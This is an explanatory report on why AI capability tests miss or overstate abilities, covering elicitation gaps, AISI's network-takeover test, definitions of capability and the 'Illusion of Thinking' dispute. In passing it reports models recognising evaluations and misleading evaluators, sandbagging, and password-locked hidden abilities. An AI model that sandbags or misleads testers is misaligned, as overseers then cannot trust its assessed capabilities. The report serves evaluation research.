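# AI Capabilities Missed in Testing That Appear in New Settings or After Post-Training Enhancements

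## What capability tests are and what the 2024 international report said they miss

A capability test measures what an AI model can do, such as answer graduate-level chemistry questions, repair faulty software or break into a computer network. Developers and governments run these tests before a model's release and often after it. A success is fairly easy to interpret if the answers had not leaked into the model's training data, but a failure is harder to interpret because models have repeatedly failed a task in testing and then managed it with better instructions, more tools, more computation or further training.

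The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this in a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to break into a simulated company network and take it over completely. NIST, the US standards institute, has also used the test and says the network has about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI expects would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens (words, characters or pieces of words that the model reads or writes). The first to finish was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded only failures. A large budget was not enough by itself. AISI had given seven models dating from August 2024 to February 2026 budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and the best single run completed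 22 steps.

### Models, training and tests

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. The first stage of training, pre-training, takes the most computation. The model predicts what follows a stretch of text, and the training program corrects the weights when the prediction is inaccurate. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gives the example of a model predicting the 501st word of a Wikipedia article from the first 500.

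Post-training is the training a developer adds after that. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, and usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers do it during post-training, but anyone else who has the weights can do it too. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Testing such a model before release therefore provides little evidence about its safety unless the testers account for changes that others may make later.

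After training, people use a model by giving it a prompt, the text or other input it responds to. In tool use, the model writes commands that other software carries out, for example to run code or fetch a web page. A scaffold is the program that passes on these commands, returns the results, keeps notes and lets the model act over many steps. A model together with such additions is an AI system. In 2024, for example, ChatGPT was an AI system with GPT-4 as its model.

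One kind of capability test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Another is the dangerous-capability test, which looks for knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. "The Last Ones" is a test of this kind. If a model fails such a test, its developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous ability. The strength of this inability argument depends on how hard the testers tried. An underestimate on a general benchmark loses the developer some publicity, but one on a dangerous-capability test can lead to the release of a model with a harmful ability that nobody has prepared for.

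### The interim report of May 2024

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

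People assess such AI mainly by trying it on various inputs. Bengio's group called these trials "spot checks" that are "helpful and necessary but do not provide quantitative guarantees". A spot check shows what happened on the inputs that the testers chose. It does not measure how likely a different result is on other inputs, which make up nearly all possible inputs for a system that accepts any text.

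The group wrote that tests overestimate or underestimate abilities because a system's behaviour can vary with the circumstances, the user and later changes to its parts. The interim report gives an example of each. A model trained on text saying that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth Chancellor may still fail when someone asks who the ninth Chancellor was. A tester who asked only that question would conclude that the model lacked the fact, while one who asked about Scholz by name might well conclude the opposite.

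The group observed that users "often discover capabilities and failure modes that developers do not". Its example was the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Developers had employed red teams to attack their systems before release, but these teams seem to have missed jailbreaks. Researchers began to study jailbreaks of modern chat models only after ordinary users had found some. The group's example for components was a web browser. A system with a browser and an internet connection can retrieve information and act in ways the model alone could not.

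The group also said that tests can underestimate capabilities because testers are limited in how they prompt the most advanced models and combine them with other systems. A benchmark usually holds the prompt and surrounding software fixed so that scores stay comparable, but that setup may not suit a given model. After a model's release, researchers and users had often found better ways to draw out its abilities, such as telling it to think step by step. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded score and the best score it could reach at a stated cost. Outside testers had difficulty looking for this gap because companies increasingly kept their best models private, and fine-tuning is hard to try without the weights. There was also no widely accepted definition of "capability" to test against, since researchers observe only behaviour.

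Figures the group took from earlier research give a rough sense of scale. Many of what it called post-training algorithms had improved performance on a given benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. The term is broader than post-training in the sense above and covers fine-tuning, tools, better prompts, structured reasoning and selecting the best of several answers, which are also called post-training enhancements. A gain on one benchmark does not show how much a dangerous ability would grow. Such changes cost far less than developing the original model, so people with few resources can make them, and the group concluded that "governance processes need to take into account post-training algorithms".

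The interim report's remarks on spot checks also apply to its own negative findings. In May 2024 the group saw "not yet any substantial evidence" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The takeover of "The Last Ones" has since made that finding out of date, at least for a simulated network. The group may still have been right about the models of its day, because much of the change came from better models. When AISI gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 10 million tokens for the same attack, it completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget. A negative finding can be correct when published and go out of date as models improve, or it can be wrong from the start because the testers got too little out of the models they had. Readers can't tell from the wording of the finding which has happened.

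### From spot checks to an "evaluation gap"

The first full edition followed in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, quotes its conclusion that it was still challenging "to reliably estimate and describe the capabilities of general-purpose AI". The response criticizes the edition's focus on technical remedies but credits it with identifying fundamental problems.

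The October "First Key Update" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed many of the previous year's biggest gains to post-training and to extra computation while a model works on its answer. Both make a single test harder to rely on, because testing one configuration reveals less about a model when its performance depends more on choices made after pre-training.

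The update also reported a newer problem, seen in a small number of studies, in which models recognised that they were being tested and produced outputs that misled evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. This evidence came mostly from laboratory settings, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain what it implied for ordinary use. The update also included evidence that tests can overstate capabilities. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of its problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the questions, which inflates scores.

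*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, published in February 2026, describes an "evaluation gap", in which "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". This gap includes more than abilities that testers may have missed. When the edition discusses usefulness, it mostly describes tests that overstate how useful AI is in practice. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

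Some risks come from a model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave when nothing pushes it to do its best, rather than from its ability. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. The benchmarks did not detect this change, and the models scored close to the more reliable versions.

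A third part of the same gap is that tests can miss abilities a model has. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends heavily on the examples and the prompt in a test, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. They add that a model's effective capabilities can rise after its initial development as people give it more computation. They also write that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The edition has far more detailed examples of tests that overstated a model's abilities than of tests that missed dangerous ones. This is weak evidence about how common each error is, since an ability that every test missed goes unrecorded until somebody happens to discover it.

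In May 2024 Bengio's group saw no strong evidence that current systems raised the risk from biological weapons. During 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A lack of evidence that a model could help was no longer enough for these companies to release it without extra safeguards. Yet the 2026 edition also reports that companies and governments still base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations.

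The phrase has since entered policy debate. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap "must be promptly closed". Longer and messier benchmark tasks would bring down inflated scores, but they could still miss some abilities.

A test can miss such an ability for several reasons. The wording of the question or the format of the answer may fail to bring it out. The testers may have withheld a tool or a scaffold, or may not have thought of a use that people find later. The model may run out of tokens before it finishes, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Perhaps nobody fine-tuned the model for the task, though it is an open question whether fine-tuning would bring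 out an existing ability or teach a new one. Earlier training may also have stopped the model from showing the ability, or the model may deliberately underperform on the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

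## What it means for a model to have a capability

All of these explanations assume that the model had an ability the test missed, which is possible only if having an ability is different from passing a test of it. Bengio's group noted in 2024 that AI researchers had no agreed definition of "capability", but psychologists and philosophers had long faced the same problem with people and animals. Recent work on language models draws on both fields.

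### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, drawing on two cases from psychology. Psychologists found that babies expect things to fall, because they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Babies still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands. Research on chimpanzees had the opposite result. Their failure to learn to speak might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short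 phrases but never the grammar.

In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tried again. Elicitation, testers' efforts to get a model to show the most it can do, works the same way. Nim's failure is better evidence of inability than the silence of a chimpanzee that nobody has taught to sign, if the vocal tract was the obstacle that mattered.

Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats can pass without the knowledge, and an anxious student who has the knowledge may fail. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that people studying language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to question successes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows an ability is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that ability.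 In one of its examples, a model may receive the word "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. If it then gets a question about the letters wrong, the error is more like a failure of perception than of reasoning.

Researchers can sometimes measure knowledge that a model's answers do not show. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two estimates of grammatical knowledge, one taken directly from the probabilities a model assigns to text and one from its replies to questions. For pre-trained Gemma 3 models in the languages with the most resources, the difference in accuracy was 0.473 with 1 billion parameters and 0.070 with 27 billion. Testing the 1-billion-parameter model only through questions would therefore have greatly underestimated its grammatical knowledge.

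Stored knowledge is not the same as a capability. A model could hold the rules of chess and thousands of recorded games in its weights and be unable to find a good move in a new position. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two rival definitions of capability that treat this difference in opposite ways. Under the behavioural definition, a model has a capability over a stated set of inputs if its outputs on those inputs match the right ones closely enough. Under the mechanistic definition, a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. The behavioural definition does not cover other inputs, while the mechanistic one includes abilities that perhaps nobody could ever get the model to use.

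### Succeeding when it tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition between these two. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried.

They first consider a simpler definition, which they think most practitioners hold: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, how software picks each token, and any other program around the model. The model is only its architecture and parameters, so a better prompt changes its performance but not its capability.

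The simpler definition is flawed because a model can succeed by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking for 23 plus 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Memorised answers raise the same problem in real tests. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set was weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

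Under their full definition, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which its attempts at X reliably succeed. An output counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at doing X. They propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. The model told to output 57 fails the first check because its answer stays the same.

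To evaluate a model this way, a tester calculates the success rate among only the outputs that were attempts at the task. The tester repeats this under several sets of conditions and judges the model by the highest rate. An ordinary score combines how often the model attempts a task with how often its attempts succeed. If a model attempts 10% of the tasks and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, it scores 8%. A prompt that made it attempt every task could raise the score to 80%, if the skipped tasks were no harder than the others. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly increase the share of attempts, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

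### Objections to the conditional account

Harding and Sharadin say that their use of "trying" depends only on what explains the output, and they take no position on whether a model has a will. This answers the objection that only creatures with intentions can try, but the behavioural test still has gaps, several of which they acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the tester has no irrelevant change to make. It is also unclear how much rewording would rule out a memorised answer. Two abilities that always produce the same behaviour will look identical, and the tester may have to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

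The test can also overstate a weak model's ability. Suppose a model is bad at addition and answers 57 to one wording of a sum and 58 to another. Because only the wording changed, the tester classes the output as a non-attempt and discards it. If enough inconsistent errors are discarded this way, the success rate on the remaining answers looks excellent. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when few attempts remain, which reduces this problem, but a tester should also report the share of outputs discarded alongside the score.

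Philosophers have an older objection to definitions of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), last revised in 2025, illustrates it with a case from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so most people would say that he can't. Similarly, if a model's safety training were perfect, no prompt would get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept this objection and point to a possible repair, in which a model can do X only if some action that would lead to X is practically available to it. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces such an output. This makes ability a matter of degree, which suits a model that samples its answers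 at random.

The encyclopedia also describes a good golfer who tries and fails to make an easy putt but surely has the ability to make it. The philosopher Romy Jaster replies that ability requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations. The word "reliably" sets the same requirement in Harding and Sharadin's definition. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) found that accounts based on dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, have some of the same problems as accounts based on conditional statements. None of these proposals specifies what proportion is high enough or which situations are relevant. A useful statement about a model's capability therefore has to give both the conditions and the success rate.

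### Propensity

How often a model attempts a task is a matter of its propensity, not its capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and more ability never lowers it. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, while only a model between them takes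 the second, which is the best choice. The formula for a propensity therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely within a middle range.

The team prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates of capability and propensity together predicted the results better than either did alone. The team deliberately used easy questions so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. On a hard task, a model might fail because of either its capability or its propensity, and it would be harder to tell which.

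### The elicitation gap

Let P(m, s) be the score of model m under setup s. A setup covers the prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and any further training. If s_test is the setup in the recorded test, the elicitation gap at cost c is

gap(c) = max P(m, s) − P(m, s_test)

where the maximum runs over all setups that cost at most c. For Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts but never within 10 million tokens, a test stopped at that point would have left a gap of probably 0.3 or more at the cost of the full budget.

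Testers can try only a few of the possible setups, so the best result they find may be below the model's maximum performance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,700 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, even before anyone varies the tools or the scaffold. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that tests establish lower bounds on capability, not upper bounds, and that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, accepts this limit in its elicitation guidelines. It asks testers to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, because another team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings large gains within a week.

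A measured score can still be too high. Suppose testers try 20 setups on ten tasks each, and every setup has a true success rate of 10%. There is about a 77% chance that at least one setup will succeed on three or more tasks, giving it a measured score of at least 30%. Testers can avoid this error by running the winning setup again on new tasks. METR's guidelines have a similar safeguard, with one set of tasks for improving the setup and another for the final score. Leaked answers and faulty scoring can also inflate a result. A test gives a lower bound on the model's capability only after testers have dealt with these errors.

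The cost limit matters because almost any model could learn almost anything with enough training. A sensible limit depends on who might use the model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers assessing misuse need to consider only what people could get out of a model. A limit set that way may be too low if the worry is a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that human testers failed to find.

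### Not shown, suppressed or absent

A large gap does not establish why the model failed the test. The model may already have been able to do the task, but the test setup did not bring out the ability. Training may have suppressed the ability, so that the model did not show it even though it was still stored in the parameters. Or the model may have lacked the ability until someone taught it.

The best evidence that a model already had an ability is that it succeeds, with the same weights, in a new setup that does not supply the answer. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found that three models rarely offered supernatural or other non-causal solutions unprompted, but produced them in 80–87% of trials when researchers explicitly asked for them. This check was exploratory, with 30 trials per model, but it is enough to show that the models were able to produce such solutions even though they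 rarely did so unprompted.

When a task has several steps, testers can also supply the results of earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's success on a step with no help, with the correct results of the steps it depends on, and with false results. If a model misreads a chart and gets a calculation wrong, but calculates correctly when given the right figures, then the misreading caused the error. The model still can't do the whole task alone, but testers know which step to work on.

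Comparing a model with its earlier or fine-tuned versions can reveal that an ability was suppressed. An earlier version may have done the task before a round of training, or a small amount of fine-tuning may bring the ability back across many tasks, including some the fine-tuning did not cover. *The Elicitation Game* deliberately created such cases by training models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password. It then tried to recover the abilities without the password and reports that fine-tuning worked best. Unlike someone testing an ordinary model, the researchers already knew the hidden abilities were there.

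If a model lacks an ability, a new prompt should help little, and improvement should require substantial training. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, but they accept success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original could already do the task. They suggest using the amount of computation the fine-tuning takes to measure how difficult the ability is to elicit. Comparing the model with one known to lack the ability would strengthen the evidence. If the second model learns just as fast from the same examples, the examples probably taught the ability. Some cases will remain mixed, because a model may have most of the component skills and need training for the last one. Researchers disagree in particular about whether reinforcement learning elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones.

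### A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a model succeeds on a single attempt, is 1%, ten attempts all fail about 90% of the time, but 100 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time. If all ten attempts fail, p could still be as high as 26%, because ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. For larger numbers of attempts, this 95% upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts.

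| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.1% | 95% upper bound on p after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |

Whether a success rate of one in a thousand amounts to a capability depends partly on how often random guessing would succeed. Guessing a three-digit code works that often, so the rate shows no skill at that task, but it is far above chance for writing a working program of 200 lines. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds, one close to zero, below which a model effectively cannot do a task, and a higher one, above which it can do the task reliably. A rate of 0.1% would usually fall between them.

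The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. Someone who can check answers automatically can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that works, while an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm gets only one attempt. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how developers should run these tests, therefore recommends allowing many attempts where the threat would allow them, as in coding.

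The formula applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. A score of 1% might mean that a model has a 1% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. More attempts help only in the first case. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore reports a floor, the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share it solves at least once. In a made-up example, a model attempts ten tasks four times each, solving nine every time and the tenth never, so both measures are 90%. If it can no longer solve three of the nine, both fall to 60%. If it still solves all nine at least once but none every time, the floor drops to zero and the ceiling stays at 90%.

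### Supplied answers, skilled users and refusals

A model that succeeds only when it has a database containing the answer can look things up. To test whether it can do more, a tester can put a false answer in the database. If the model repeats the false answer, it was copying, and by Harding and Sharadin's test its output was not an attempt to solve the problem. The model and database together may still be dangerous if users have the same database. In that case, it is useful to compare people using both with the same people using the database and an ordinary search tool.

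Fine-tuning a model on the answers to a test may teach it only those answers. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who seems to detect forged Ming vases but has memorised which of the vases in front of him are fake. He could work for an auctioneer who only showed him those vases, but he would fail with a new one. Testing a model on new questions of the same kind shows whether it has learned more than the answers. A suspiciously high score is not enough to establish memorisation, and METR tells testers to collect specific evidence of it, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before they exclude a task.

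Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. When a model needs a skilled user, these are two separate claims to test. If an expert chooses the approach and corrects every mistake, much of the ability belongs to the expert. Testers can estimate the model's contribution by comparing experts who have the model with experts who do not, and then doing the same with novices. In the formula for the elicitation gap, the user's help is part of the setup and the expert's time is part of the cost.

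A model that can do a task but declines has the capability but not the propensity. It also keeps the capability when an outside filter blocks every harmful answer, even though the complete system cannot deliver one. METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. Its guidelines let testers fix the problem and run the task again, continue from the point of refusal, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is the cautious choice, but a model may refuse a task that it would also have failed, and METR acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate. Only a run in which the model attempts the whole task can show whether it has the ability, and even then it might be sandbagging.

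## Abilities hidden by the wording and format of a test

An arithmetic question on a benchmark tests more than arithmetic. The model also has to understand the wording, remember the instructions, put the answer in the required format and finish within the length limit. Researchers call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands. If the model fails at any of them, the test records a failure at arithmetic. If success at each is independent of the others, the chances multiply:

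P(scored correct) = P(solves the problem) × P(follows the format) × P(finishes within the limit)

A model that solves 90% of the problems, follows the format 80% of the time and finishes 75% of the time will score only 54%.

The software that reads the answers can introduce further errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a bug in one such program that created a false gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall scores. Gringras found the bug by comparing the scores with the raw responses. In the study's main experiment, 625 responses were empty, and 519 of those had reached the limit on output length. Gringras excluded the empty responses. A tester who marked them wrong would have mistaken the effect of the length limit for a lack of ability.

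### Examples and step-by-step prompts

After pre-training alone, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the real question, which makes the task and the answer format clear. Lampinen used this method to respond to a report that language models could not handle nested grammar, as in "the keys that the man holds are old", where the verb "are" belongs to "keys", not the nearer "man". With a few examples in the prompt, the models could do the task.

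Hu and Frank (2024) found that auxiliary demands hide more of the ability of smaller models than of larger ones. The Gemma 3 results on grammatical knowledge, described earlier, have the same pattern. Comparing a small model with a large one can therefore exaggerate the difference in the ability the test is meant to measure.

Other prompts helped models solve the problem itself. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that telling a model to think step by step could help even without examples. Neither method changed the models' weights, so earlier tests that asked for an immediate answer had underestimated these models.

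Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being asked. When Gringras instructed five recent models to reason step by step on 200 questions, their accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 percentage points. The questions covered common misconceptions, social bias and facts about AI, which rarely need many steps of reasoning, so the gain might be larger in mathematics. The instruction also had no effect on DeepSeek V3.2, which ran with its reasoning mode off.

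Turning that mode on or off can still make a large difference. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared models with and without reasoning on puzzles of increasing size. The reasoning versions did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. On small ones, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On large ones, both versions failed completely, a result that started a long dispute.

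### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee's team at Apple chose puzzles because a simulator could check every move and the difficulty was easy to adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacked blocks. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens but no tools, and they had to list every move.

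Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to near zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. The commentary *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the result as further evidence that such models cannot reason reliably outside what their training covered.

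In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the test. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had received zero on unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long answers caused the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. In a rerun posted online, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could not afford enough trials for firm statistics.

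Shojaee's team responded with a revised version that leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintained that the main finding still held. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 required, long before the model could have reached its token limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's revised calculation also weakens the objection about length, since 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks and most models failed before nine. Lawsen attributes this to the models choosing to stop early.

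Occasional errors could also cause a collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability p raised to the number of moves. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list if p = 99% | Chance of a perfect list if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
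| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | close to 0 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model that gets 99% of moves right would seem competent with five disks and hopeless with nine, even though it reasons the same way in both cases. Its first error would come at about move 100 on average. An early first error is therefore evidence against the token limit as the cause of failure, but it is what we would expect from random slips.

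*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. Some of Apple's results fit less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which a fixed error rate would not predict. Shojaee's team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed. Sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but errors could still build up because a model's most probable next token can be wrong.

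Later reruns changed the conditions one at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to eight disks. No answer was cut off, and the study concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position it had reached. It still failed from about eight disks, and a tendency to avoid long answers does not easily explain that failure. This format did not remove every extra demand, however, because the model still had to make the same number of correct moves and now had to work out the next ones from each new position.

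On River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with ten trials of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. Shojaee's team had given a similar reason for not simply enlarging the boat, which they said makes the puzzle a poor test of planning. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. But it had little trouble with a boat for two, the size with which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. At least part of that failure was probably specific to those models and not a limit of reasoning models in general.

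Much of the disagreement was about which ability the puzzles should measure. Lawsen's test is good evidence that the models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee's team object that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so a correct program would reveal little about reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning without aids. But their own test also required hundreds of moves without an error, and the models did no better when given the algorithm. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a known method, and the test is weak evidence that they could not find one. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a forum post about the dispute, calls it a "classic blunder" to overlook mundane explanations of a result in favour of the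 grander hypothesis.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

The answer format can change a model's score even when the question stays the same. In a multiple-choice test, the model may recognise the right answer or rule out the others, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. An open-ended question removes this help. In earlier research that Gringras reviews, removing the options lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average, and changing their order could shift it by 13–75%.

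Gringras measured the effect by giving five models 220 questions in both formats.

| What the questions measured | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
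| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The first three rows measure safety behaviour, which reflects propensity more than capability. MMLU, a broad exam, was the comparison for capability, and the open format lowered its score. Part of that drop came from three of the 50 MMLU items, which referred to options the model could no longer see. Without them, the drop when the models answered directly shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

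A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between the two formats' results combine the effects of format and scoring. These differences can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion most often in multiple-choice form (57.1%), but Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often in open-ended form (75.0%).

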